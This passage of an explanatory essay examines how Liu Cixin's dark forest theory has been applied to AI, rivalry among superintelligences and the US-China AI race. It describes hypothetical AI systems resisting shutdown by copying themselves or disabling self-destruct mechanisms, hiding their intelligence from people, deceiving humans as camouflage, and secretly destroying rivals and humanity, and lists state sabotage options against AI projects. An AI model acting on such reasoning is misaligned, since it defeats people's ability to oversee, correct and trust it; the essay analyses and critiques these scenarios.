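Zhang Xiaoyu also worries that an AI could ruin humanity by giving it a technological explosion. In Liu's argument, such an explosion can make a weak civilization dangerous to a strong one, but Zhang's concern is that it would make the weak civilization dangerous to itself, for instance by giving millions of people weapons that no institution was ready to control. This could happen even if the AI meant well. A superintelligence that wanted humanity gone, but didn't want to be on record as breaking the contract, could also hand over the technology and wait for humans to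 destroy themselves.

### What Liu says about AI

Liu also worries that people might hand power over to AI. *现实的引力与想象的边界* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a March 2026 conversation about AI among Liu, the investor Mi Lei, the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360. Liu expects people to give AI repetitive work first and then more important decisions, until it runs most of society. He calls this a road of no return. AI might give the power back if people asked, but by then they might not want it or know how to use it.

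Zhou described how this could happen in software. AI would write far more code than people could review, so people would leave review and maintenance to AI as well, and eventually lose the ability to write code themselves. Neither man's account of how people could lose control assumes that the AI is hostile.

Mi then gave Liu a clear opening to apply the dark forest to AI by calling cosmic sociology the core of *The Three-Body Problem* and asking how he would write powerful AI into the story. Liu instead said his best example of AI in science fiction was *The Wandering Earth*, in which people push the planet out of the solar system to escape a catastrophe. He said that if he rewrote it now, he would add the option of uploading everyone to servers, since a whole population living in one small machine would be much easier to save. He then discussed jobs and the distribution of income. Zhou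 envisioned a future society of ten billion AI agents, with their own identities and ways of communicating, that ends up living in peace with people.

Liu came closest to applying the dark forest argument to AI in an October 2026 interview marking twenty years since *The Three-Body Problem* began to appear. Chen (2026) reports in *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* that Liu called AI a philosophical "other", like aliens in the universe. Liu said that if AI passes the singularity, the point at which its intelligence rapidly outgrows ours, while humans stay as they are, AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question. His wording recalls the survival axiom and his advice to assume the worst about whoever lives beyond the solar system.

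But Liu mentions no chain of suspicion between people and AI, and he recommends neither hiding from AI nor attacking it first. His warning applies only if humans stay as they are. Chen quotes him as saying, "If we cannot beat it, we can join it," and Liu expects humans to change through brain-computer interfaces and closer integration with machines.

In March Liu had been much less hopeful about joining with AI. When Mi suggested that humans and machines would merge, Liu said people might just be comforting themselves. He compared AI to an express train that would pass us in an instant without stopping and keep getting further ahead, so adding a small human part to it would hardly matter. This is close to a technological explosion in which humanity is the civilization left behind, and it undermines the remedy he offered in October.

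The fuller English version of the October interview, People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), omits the comparison with aliens and includes his statement that he has "a strong affection for AI". He thinks that people evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread into the wider universe with their present abilities. AI could, and it would carry on Earth's civilization in a future that "may not belong to humans" but would still have meaning. Liu presents AI as humanity's heir but doesn't explain what would happen to the people it succeeds, and an AI that took their place too early could be as dangerous to them as an enemy.

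Liu also has second thoughts about how people have used his novels. He told People's Daily that he might now hesitate before including some of the darker themes, which he had meant as narrative devices, and that he sometimes feels he has "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control". He regrets the effect on readers, but he added that his basic view of the world had not changed. Still, because he describes these ideas as devices for holding readers' attention, he gives little support to anyone who wants to use them as a theory of AI.

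### Minds that cannot hide

Chinese writers on AI have also drawn on the Trisolarans' ability to read each other's thoughts. In *“三体文明”的两个特点及其对科学发展的启示*, Wu Zhongliang (2024), of China's Institute of Earthquake Forecasting, attributes the Trisolarans' advanced science to this way of communicating and suggests that AI could give human scientists a similar ability. A Trisolaran can share a result by thinking it, while a human scientist must write it up, get it through review and hope that readers in other countries understand it.

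Wu estimates that an exchange that takes human scientists a month would take Trisolarans an hour, and concludes that their technology would advance at least 100 to 1,000 times as fast. This conclusion is too high because communication is only part of research. If a project has eleven months of experiments and one month of communication, cutting the communication to an hour makes the project only about 9 percent faster. The gain would be larger in fields where people spend most of their time explaining and checking results.

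In Wu's account, AI could turn results into standard reports and help readers find, translate and understand them. It could also expose lies. Deception works when one side knows more than the other, and false stories tend to contradict themselves somewhere, so a system that compares many claims quickly would catch more of them. As the rewards of honesty and the losses from lying grew, open communication would become an equilibrium that nobody had to impose.

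Whether this happens depends on whether AI gives more help to liars or to those checking their claims. Suppose a liar gains 10 if a lie succeeds and loses 10 if someone exposes it. Once the chance of exposure passes 50 percent, the liar can expect to lose on average. AI that checks claims raises this chance, but AI that invents consistent stories and supporting data lowers it. Wu argues that AI will make exposure more likely but says little about how it could help liars.

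Wu is more worried about control. Rulers could use AI to police thoughts, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, or an AI that had evolved by itself could rule everyone. Wu suggests that transparency might protect against this if the rulers' minds are as open as everyone else's.

A month before posting the formal version of Luo Ji's argument in April 2026, Changkun Ou published a short note, *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era*. Ou (2026) wonders what happens if people let language models do their thinking. They might lose the habit of examining their own thoughts and become like the Trisolarans, with transparent minds, efficient communication and explosively growing technology. But in the novel, humanity survives because its Wallfacers can still plan in private. The Trisolarans later have to learn concealment too, which Ou finds a fascinating loop.

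Ou's comparison is inexact because Trisolarans can read each other, whereas a person who thinks with a language model becomes readable mainly to the model and the company that runs it. This looks more like Earth under the sophons, which pick up everything people write and reveal nothing in return. Such one-way access fails Wu's test of symmetry and would leave people as unsure about the AI as before. The closest equivalent to a Wallfacer would be someone who works out a plan without a model's help.

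Even full transparency would address only half of Luo Ji's argument. Being able to read each other's minds would remove the suspicion that leads to a preemptive strike. But if this transparency also sped up science as much as Wu and Ou expect, it would make a technological explosion more likely, which would give any outsider who could not read those minds more reason to launch a preventive strike.

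### Conflict without the dark forest

The first of four questions at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was about coexistence: "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" In an interview about the question, Zhu Konglin told People's Daily (2026) that AI is neither good nor evil in itself and that the danger comes from how people and AI interact. Chinese philosophers who expect more serious trouble have also described it without drawing on Liu.

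Zhao Tingyang worries far less about present AI systems than about one that became conscious of itself, according to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book. Such a system could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them, along with society's, to suit its needs. Zhao wants developers to build in self-destruct mechanisms. He also wants a world political order with the authority to stop anyone from taking extreme technological risks. It would be based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", a classical Chinese idea of a world that excludes nobody.

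This authority resembles the enforcer in Ou's model, but it would govern the people who build AI and might have little power over a superintelligence that already existed. The self-destruct mechanism is meant for that case, but it could create its own Hobbesian trap. A superintelligence that expected people to trigger the mechanism in a panic would have a reason to disable it first, and people who suspected this would have a reason to trigger it sooner.

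In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, considers what a superintelligence might do when people try to switch it off. It might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or talk them out of it. Yang hopes it would switch itself off because it treats humanity as its highest purpose. A superintelligence with that purpose would pose little danger in the first place, so this describes the desired outcome without explaining how to achieve it.

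Yang also proposes a contract, an "intelligent contract" that people and superintelligence would keep because they have no basic reason to harm each other and both develop better together. Each benefits directly from the other, so the agreement needs no future judge. Yang's contract lasts only while people have something to offer, whereas Zhang Xiaoyu's is designed for when they no longer do. If human and AI civilizations came into conflict anyway, Yang would have them seek a settlement through dialogue, which Luo Ji thought useless between civilizations at different stars.

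Yang and Luo Ji take opposite views of how people should treat a being whose intentions they cannot check. Luo Ji concludes that people must assume the worst, while Yang suggests that unconditional trust, like Abraham's trust in God, may be the only attitude open to them. Yang takes the comparison from the philosopher Kierkegaard, and it isn't reassuring, since Abraham's trust meant being ready to kill his son. Both men skip the intermediate course recommended in the game theory of first strikes, which is to estimate the danger and act on the estimate.

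The closest parallel to Liu's forest is an older image, "the law of the jungle". Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University use it in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* (2023) to describe a society with room for only one kind of advanced intelligence, where each new kind wipes out the last. They contrast this with a society in which several kinds live together to their mutual benefit. They think that humans would have no advantage in a fight with a superintelligence and should aim for the second society. They recommend giving AI compassion, recognizing it as a moral agent if it is conscious of itself, and dropping the demand that it only ever obey.

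Wang and Ma describe the task as moving from a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to a positive-sum game, in which both can gain. That change would not be enough to prevent conflict, because the stag hunt between two civilizations is already positive-sum and can still end in war. People and AI would also need a reason to expect restraint from each other. Recognizing AI's moral standing might provide one by making an unprovoked shutdown less likely, but Wang and Ma give no payoffs that would show how much difference it makes.

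Chinese readers met the language of a struggle for survival long before Liu, when Yan Fu translated Thomas Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics* around the end of the nineteenth century. His readers feared for their country's existence, and he dropped "Ethics" from the title. Tong (2026), in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻*, finds Yan's version still useful for understanding rivalry between states but wants to restore Huxley's ethics for the age of AI. Huxley thought that people in society have largely secured the means of survival and compete mainly for the means of enjoyment. Tong applies this to the treatment of workers and the weak. It also bears on Liu's first axiom, because two sides have much more to bargain with when they are competing for comforts, which they can divide, than when each believes its existence is at stake.

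## How has it been applied to rivalry between AI systems?

Writers who apply the dark forest argument to several powerful AIs disagree about what would happen. One expects the AIs to stay small and leave each other alone, another expects the strongest to destroy the rest in secret, and a third suspects that a very intelligent machine may already be hiding from us. They disagree mainly because their assumptions differ about how reliably an attack would work and who would notice it.

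### Staying small

The investor Albert Wenger makes the hopeful case in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (artificial superintelligences), a 2025 post on his blog Continuations. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted something like the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Wenger points out that the original project led to a stable peace only because spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Once two countries had the bomb, using it was suicidal. He thinks many superintelligences would check each other in the same way. Any that considered trying to dominate would have to expect the others to attack it, whether or not any of them cared about people. Each would therefore stay "dark", which for Wenger means keeping only enough resources to keep pursuing its aims.

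The post conflates two kinds of restraint. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that the other exists and can retaliate, so governments make sure their enemies know about their weapons. An AI that hides from its rivals can't threaten them. It holds back because it fears onlookers it can't see, and Dam's results show that beliefs about such onlookers can favor a strike as well as restraint.

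Fear of rivals also has to outweigh the rewards of growth. Suppose that growing large enough to be conspicuous would let an AI achieve 50 percent more, and that each rival has a 5 percent chance of noticing and destroying it. Growing would be worth the risk with seven rivals but not with eight. If growing would let the AI achieve ten times as much, there would have to be 45 rivals before staying small was the better choice.

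In *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, Dhillon (2025) considers alien civilizations as possible rivals to AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.) Older civilizations, which may themselves be superintelligences, might destroy a machine that expanded quickly or broke away from its makers, but might ignore biological life because it spreads slowly and is hard to transport. Dhillon concludes that an AI's safest course is to stay so closely tied to humanity that its growth looks like ordinary human progress. Dhillon recommends this as a precaution in case the universe is hostile, but doesn't claim that it is.

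The disguise would not fool the hunters Luo Ji describes, who shoot even infants. A civilization that feared a technological explosion would have little reason to spare a planet because its inhabitants seemed to be developing slowly. The disguise could also harm the people who provide it. Dhillon's AI would keep social and technological change within normal historical bounds, which might mean holding back discoveries that people badly wanted. If the watchers could pick up our broadcasts, the AI would probably have to deceive us as well.

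### A war nobody notices

*The Silent War* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, predicts conflict rather than the peace Wenger describes. In its scenario, an AI whose goal is to remain unchallenged prepares in secret until it is certain it can destroy every copy of its rival, then strikes once and disguises the result as a technical failure. Researchers see only that an advanced system has stopped working, and they start again. Because people can always build another rival, the AI eventually kills them too and, with no threats left, shuts itself down.

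The essay doesn't mention Liu, but a reader recognized the dark forest argument in it and objected that it is hard for an attacker to be certain of success and also stay hidden. To be certain, the attacker must learn how its rival's systems work and where they are weak, which requires intrusion that the rival can detect. If the attacker guesses instead, it stays hidden but the attack may fail.

The same reader noted that a weaker AI facing such a patient enemy could attack before it was sure of winning, to disrupt the enemy's preparations. The author replied that an AI would take this gamble only if waiting were clearly worse. But waiting is clearly worse for an AI that expects a stronger rival to destroy it without warning, so early, visible attacks should be common in A. Nobody's world.

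The reader also thought the argument implied that the United States should have launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The author answered that nuclear war is disastrous even for the winner, whereas an AI that eliminated its competitors would not suffer that harm. The AI would avoid harm only if its strike worked and no third party responded, and those are the points in dispute.

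A. Nobody argues that cooperation would collapse even if 99 percent of AIs wanted it, because a single rogue would force all the others to attack first. The numbers don't support this. If one AI in a hundred is a rogue and nobody knows which, an AI that attacks a rival at random has about a 1 percent chance of hitting the rogue. In Ou's two-player model, a 1 percent threat justifies striking only if strikes fail less than 1 percent of the time. The peaceful AIs would have much more reason to work together to find the rogue than to attack each other.

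In a later version of the essay, A. Nobody blames the war on AIs that people build to hunt other AIs. This explanation is easier to believe, since it requires only one reckless government or company. But an AI built to hunt is closer to Saberhagen's berserkers than to Liu's hunters.

The hypothesis is hard to test in either version. A. Nobody suggests watching for advanced AI projects that collapse for no apparent reason, but also expects the attacker to make the collapses look like ordinary failures, so a series of either kind would fit the hypothesis.

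### A machine that plays dumb

Bogna Konior, a media theorist at NYU Shanghai, suggests in her chapter *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence* (2025) that human intellect lies in the gap between thought and communication, where we decide what to disclose and what to keep secret. Liu's Trisolarans have no such gap. Konior returns to the idea in her book *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (2026), and in an extract published in Big Think she calls silence and deception "the measures of intelligence".

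This reverses Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine shows its intelligence by conversing like a person. A book review and interview in The Philosophical Salon traces Konior's alternative partly to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who imagined a machine that plays dumb to avoid trouble. A machine that became aware of its surroundings would find people openly discussing whether to switch it off, and so have good reason to keep quiet. In *Conversations on lifestyle*, a discussion with the media scholar David Cecchetto, Konior says that "Any smart AI would hide the extent of its intelligence from you" and that superintelligence might already exist without our knowing. She likes the idea because it creates a test that no machine can pass, which Cecchetto compares to a witch hunt.

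Konior is right that a machine's poor performance proves little, because the machine may have been either unable or unwilling to do better. Tests and conversations can show that a machine has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. The machine's own account of its limits doesn't help much, because a machine that was hiding something would give the same account.

If a weak machine and a concealed superintelligence behave identically, a machine's modest behavior is no evidence either way about whether it is hiding something. Someone who thought there was a one in a thousand chance of a hidden superintelligence should still think so after talking to an unimpressive chatbot. To learn more, they would need evidence that the machine can't easily control, such as what happens inside it or how much computing power it uses.

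Secrecy is also a doubtful measure of intelligence. Liu's Trisolarans cannot hide their thoughts from one another, yet they are far more advanced than humans. Keeping secrets helps humanity against them without making it more intelligent than they are. The usefulness of secrecy depends on how much danger an AI is in. Konior's theory best fits an AI of intermediate strength, because one too strong for anyone to stop would gain little from hiding, and a very weak one would have nothing to hide. If AIs improve gradually, the first that try to hide will probably do it badly, and people may catch some of them.

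The interviewer for The Philosophical Salon asked whether Konior's argument was too anthropomorphic. She replied that nobody knows which traits are exclusively human, and that describing AI in human terms might be a way of communicating with it rather than a claim about what it is. This is a reason to use human terms, but it doesn't support the prediction that a smart AI would hide. That prediction assumes that the AI wants to avoid being switched off, or wants something else that being switched off would prevent. Her point about training supports it better. AI learns from what people post online, including their fears of AI and their plans for stopping it, so it could pick up the idea that people are a threat without having to work it out.

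### Waiting while rivals multiply

The same questions about hiding and striking arise without Liu's metaphor. One argument from the Effective Altruism Forum concerns a hostile AI that would need years to grow strong enough to defeat humanity. Waiting improves its chances, but also gives people time to build more AIs with different goals, which it would have to defeat as well. Each new version of the same AI could also be a rival if its makers have changed its goals.

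Let the AI's chance of defeating humanity start at *p* and grow by a factor of *a* each year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by a factor of *b*. If each AI is equally likely to win the final struggle, an attack after *t* years brings overall victory with probability

*p*(*a*/*b*)<sup>*t*</sup>

until the chance of defeating humanity reaches 100 percent. Suppose *p* is 1 percent, the AI's chance doubles every year, and the number of AIs grows by half. The AI should wait between six and seven years, by which time it is certain to defeat humanity but has about fourteen rivals. Its overall chance is then about 7 percent. If the growth rates are the other way round, waiting only makes things worse, and the AI should attack immediately, although it will fail 99 times out of 100.

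An AI that improves slowly therefore has the most reason to attack early. If most hostile AIs were like this, people would see a series of failed attacks rather than a silent war. People might even get help from the other AIs, which would have a reason to stop whichever AI was about to win.

This argument assumes that the AIs' goals have no limit and can't be reconciled, so only one can win in the end. If they could strike a reliable bargain, most of the reasons for haste would disappear. Even without a bargain, a small change in payoffs can decide whether they cooperate. Suppose two AIs each get 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 51 and its victim gets 10. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other does. But if a third AI might notice the attack, and this lowers the lone attacker's expected payoff to 49, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual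 restraint is an equilibrium.

### Can the second AI defend itself in time?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, consider how an attack would go in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper about whether the future would contain one superintelligence or several. In their basic model, a leader tries to disable a laggard before the laggard has a defense ready. Let *L* be the leader's head start, *A* the time it needs to prepare an attack, and *D* the time the laggard needs to prepare a defense. The leader wins if

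*A* < *L* + *D*

If the leader has a head start of 60 days, its attack takes 6 days and the laggard's defense takes 3, the leader wins easily. If the head start is only 15 days and the attack takes 30, the laggard is safe from day 18, before the attack is finished. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty about each figure, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of winning in the second case at about 0.3 percent.

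The model helps to show the problem with waiting for a perfect secret attack. Suppose the laggard is 30 days behind and needs 10 days to defend itself, so the leader has 40 days to attack. In 20 days the leader could prepare an attack with a 70 percent chance of success, but it would need 60 days to be certain. A. Nobody's attacker would wait for certainty and miss its chance to take the gamble.

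In the basic model, the speed of AI growth makes no difference because both AIs take equally long to become capable of attack or defense. Liu's technological explosion seems to play no role, but only because the model treats a completed defense as permanent. If the leader kept improving, a defense that works today might fail next month. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that more realistic models would favor the leader, which could use its head start to gather information and resources.

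Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the leader to have the advantage when there are only two AIs, because attack is often easier than defense in cybersecurity, at least when neither side has invested much. But they find that adding more AIs favors defense. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals has only a 35 percent chance of defeating them all, though it might still have a 90 percent chance if all ten share the same weakness. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader also has more reason to defend itself, since a stronger rival may already be preparing to attack.

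The paper also recommends giving each AI less information about its rivals' capabilities. An AI that can't tell how strong its rival is has less reason to expect an attack to work, which in Ou's terms lowers the strike success it can count on. This doesn't contradict Liu's claim that civilizations attack because they know too little about each other, since his chain of suspicion is about intentions. An AI that can't tell what its rival wants has more reason to fear it, which in Ou's terms raises the base threat. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice, because a rival that seems peaceful but may be very strong is also frightening.

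Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several competing AIs are more likely than a single dominant one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand and the leading competitors are closely matched. In the model, close competition means a small *L*. By contrast, according to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years assume that one AI or one project will dominate. Those scenarios leave little room for a dark forest because it requires at least two competitors.

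### Would people be safer with many AIs?

The arguments give people very different prospects:

| | Who hides | From whom | Who strikes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger | Every superintelligence | The others | The others, if one grows conspicuous | AIs may leave them alone or join forces against them |
| Dhillon | An AI, among people | Older civilizations in space | Those civilizations, if they notice it | They survive as its camouflage |
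| A. Nobody | The attacker | Its rivals and people | The strongest AI | They die after the rival AIs |
| Konior | Any sufficiently intelligent AI | People | Perhaps people, if they find it | They don't know it exists |
| Slow takeover | A hostile AI that is still growing | People and rival AIs | First, those that gain least by waiting | They face repeated attacks, but rivalry may save them |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Nobody | – | The leader, if it expects to win | They are probably safer with several AIs |

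Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the last of these with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. The main danger is a long war in which people become civilian casualties.

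Having several AIs offers the most protection if their values are independent. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten independent AIs is aligned is 65 percent. But if developers all use similar methods that fail in the same way, the chance could be as low as 10 percent, the same as with one AI. Even if one of the ten is aligned, it might be too weak to protect anyone, and its rivals might attack it first.

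Wenger hopes that people could be safe even if none of the AIs were aligned, because each would be afraid to grow more powerful. But his superintelligences watch only for rivals that are becoming too powerful, so they would have no reason to intervene against one that harmed people without gaining much power.

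## Does it describe the AI rivalry between the United States and China?

The dark forest argument describes only part of the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Both governments have reason to fear, as Liu's civilizations do, that a rival will suddenly leap ahead and become impossible to resist. But the two countries know where to find each other, and they talk and trade. Each could also stop the other's AI projects without destroying the other country, and the best-known plan for keeping the peace between them depends on this ability.

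### The axioms rewritten for states

An essay on AI policy from July 2026 adapts Luo Ji's two axioms and two concepts to governments. A state's first need is security. Its security depends, or seems to depend, on ever greater AI capability, which requires scarce inputs such as chips and rare earths. A state willing to share its AI can't count on others to share theirs. And one country may build an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. The author is skeptical about that last possibility but thinks belief in it is enough to drive governments.

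The author is pessimistic about cooperation. Every country would gain if all of them shared their models and safety tools, but a country that shares may help a rival that gives nothing back. For the same reason, each country has an incentive to slow its rival down. The author sees a sign of this in Washington's accusation that the makers of Kimi K3, a cheap and powerful Chinese model, trained it on answers extracted from an American one.

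The argument is much weaker if countries are seeking security rather than survival. In Ou's model, the case for hiding depends on the rule that no ordinary gain can outweigh extinction. But governments often accept some risk to their security in exchange for trade or votes, so a large enough gain from cooperation can outweigh a small danger. If each country would share as long as it expected the others to, sharing is also a stag hunt, and the countries lack a reason to expect it of each other. Some of the inputs also aren't scarce. Any number of countries can use the same published model, although two can't use the same chip at once.

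The author makes one exception, for research into whether machines are conscious. Recognizing an AI as conscious would limit what a state could do with it, so no government gains by being the first to find out. Rivals might therefore study the question together, just as China, Russia and the United States all take part in the fusion project ITER. But if no government wants to be first, none will be eager to pay for the research. Safety research may be a better candidate, because each country benefits if the other keeps control of its AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that joint work on safety might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail.

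### Can a novel show what a state believes?

Luke Herrington thinks Liu's novel can teach Western governments how China sees deterrence. In *Why Western Strategists Should Continue Reading Liu Cixin's The Dark Forest* (2026), an essay for E-International Relations, he argues that Liu turns deterrence from a theory of international politics into a law governing all societies, whether planets or nation-states. If China sees security this way, he writes, this has "staggering implications" for geopolitics. Herrington also recommends the novel because it can help readers understand Chinese culture and future Chinese ideas about power in space, and because it may influence the country's future leaders.

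In a 2021 article in a US Air Force journal, Whitman Cobb searched the trilogy for strategies, partly to help military planners think beyond their usual assumptions. This use of fiction is the easiest to defend, because a strategy can be worth considering even if no one in Beijing believes in it. In *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction*, Callahan makes the much bolder claim that fiction is the best way to understand China's global strategy.

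Chenchen Zhang studied how Chinese readers use the trilogy online. Its admirers include the "industrial party", techno-nationalists who think that advanced countries always threaten backward ones and who dismiss appeals to morality. Someone asked on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, why humanity chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. The most popular answers compare Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. One, from the official account of the Communist Youth League, received more than 80,000 votes. Users likened Luo Ji's deterrence to Mao's ideas about nuclear weapons. They also blamed the choice of Cheng Xin on Trisolaran cultural influence, mocking Chinese liberals who admire America. Some Chinese critics attack the trilogy as social Darwinist, misogynistic and totalitarian.

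Zhang warns against treating any of this as a uniquely "Chinese view of the world". Neorealism, the theory cosmic sociology most resembles, comes from the United States. Barack Obama endorsed the trilogy, and nobody takes that as evidence of American policy. A bestseller shows what many people enjoy reading, but evidence of a state's beliefs would have to show that its officials accept the idea and act differently because of it. The Youth League's answer comes closest, since the Communist Party runs the League, but it is still a comment about a fictional character.

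In these readings China is also the weaker side, trying to frighten off a stronger one. Herrington likewise describes dark forest deterrence as the strategy of minor states facing a great power. An American planner who took the novel's popularity as a sign that China meant to strike first would be drawing a different lesson from the novel than its fans do.

That mistake could be dangerous. In Ou's example, striking is the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above 30 percent. A planner who raised their estimate from 25 to 35 percent after reading the novel would then favor striking, although nothing in China had changed. If Chinese planners learned of the new estimate, they would have a reason to raise their own.

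### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence could attack the project without attacking the rest of the country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a plan on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under this plan, if any state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals will threaten sabotage anyway and that governments should make the practice more orderly.

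In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they expect such threats. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm nuclear powers. Its rivals would not trust a promise not to do so. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the work of designing better AIs. This might also produce a machine that nobody could control, so even the country's allies would have reason to object.

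The projects are also easy targets for now. Their data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable links.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists what a saboteur might do, from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, covert damage such as cutting cables, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes on data centers, and nuclear strikes. A nuclear strike could include an explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics throughout the target country. A state would probably start with the mildest steps and go further only if its rival carried on. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke each step, build data centers far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people, and eventually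 inspect each other's data centers.

A country would sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears what Liu calls a technological explosion. The rival may have threatened nobody, but it is about to become too strong. Hendrycks and Khoja call such attacks preemptive, but an attack made for this reason is preventive. Unlike the victims of Luo Ji's hunters, a country that loses an AI project survives and can negotiate afterwards.

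### How it differs from Luo Ji's broadcast

The plan also resembles Luo Ji's own threat to reveal the position of Trisolaris, the subject of Navarro and Pereau's deterrence game. The two kinds of deterrence differ in several ways:

| | Luo Ji's broadcast | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | An invasion is hard to miss | Spies may overlook or misread a rival's progress |
| Attribution | The Trisolarans know who is threatening them, but not who would destroy them | The state that makes the threat also carries it out, perhaps secretly |
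| Credibility | Depends on one person's willingness to doom two worlds | High for cyberattacks, much lower for missile strikes on a nuclear power |
| Harm to oneself | Probably total | Little from the sabotage itself, but it could lead to war |

The most important difference may be timing. In the novel, the broadcast still works after the Trisolarans have conquered Earth, so they cannot escape it by winning quickly. Sabotage is useful only before the rival builds superintelligence, because a country that has it might be able to protect itself. A state that races fast enough could therefore avoid sabotage.

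*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to a race for AGI. Suppose a nuclear power is considering a first strike. Let *q* be the chance that the strike disarms its enemy, *D* the damage if the enemy retaliates, and *I* the cost of launching. Striking pays only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*

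If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory has to be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with a 50 percent chance of success, and more than 910 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. A first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive, because a state that waits is safe.

Waiting isn't safe in a race for AGI. The loser ends up with almost nothing if the winner controls its AI, and both sides are ruined if the winner fails to control it. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore makes both racing and waiting less attractive, so it discourages racing less than it would if waiting were safe. Threats of sabotage are meant to add a penalty that applies only to racing.

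### Would the threat work?

Delaney divides the prediction into three claims, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. The first, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely, is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China then carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. If each claim were 80 percent likely, the result would be 51 percent, so fairly small disagreements about each claim can make the outcome more likely than not.

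Delaney gives several reasons for doubt. Even an early superintelligence might fail to disable nuclear weapons whose command systems are not connected to outside networks. Influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. China might hope to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the leading model, and it would fear retaliation for attacks on American soil. The United States might continue its AI work in hardened or scattered data centers, or assume that Beijing was bluffing, since Beijing did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

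States may also fail to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that satellites and spies can track chips and data centers more easily than improvements in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that took much less money and hardware to develop than rival American models. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large purchase of chips for one.

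False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose China has a 2 percent chance in a given year of being close to a decisive breakthrough, and American intelligence would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if China were close and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. About 84 percent of alarms would then be false. Arnold adds that if each side expects the other to attack on such an alarm, each has a reason to attack first. This is the chain of suspicion again, and as in Ou's corrected model, it leads to war only if one side is afraid enough to act.

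Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They say most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave rivals time to respond, and they expect inspections to reduce mistakes. They are right that the danger doesn't depend on their plan, but the plan also asks governments to develop ways to sabotage each other and to regard such sabotage as legitimate. That would make it easier to act on a false alarm before any inspections were in place.

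Other critics think the penalty is too small to deter a state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by letting a rival sabotage it. As in the Trisolarans' choice, racing is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*, where *p* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, *V* is the net gain from dominance and *L* is what the state loses if the project fails. If *V* is 90 and *L* is only the 10 the state has already spent, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 90 percent likely to work. The Trisolarans had far more to lose, because *L* for them was the destruction of their planet.

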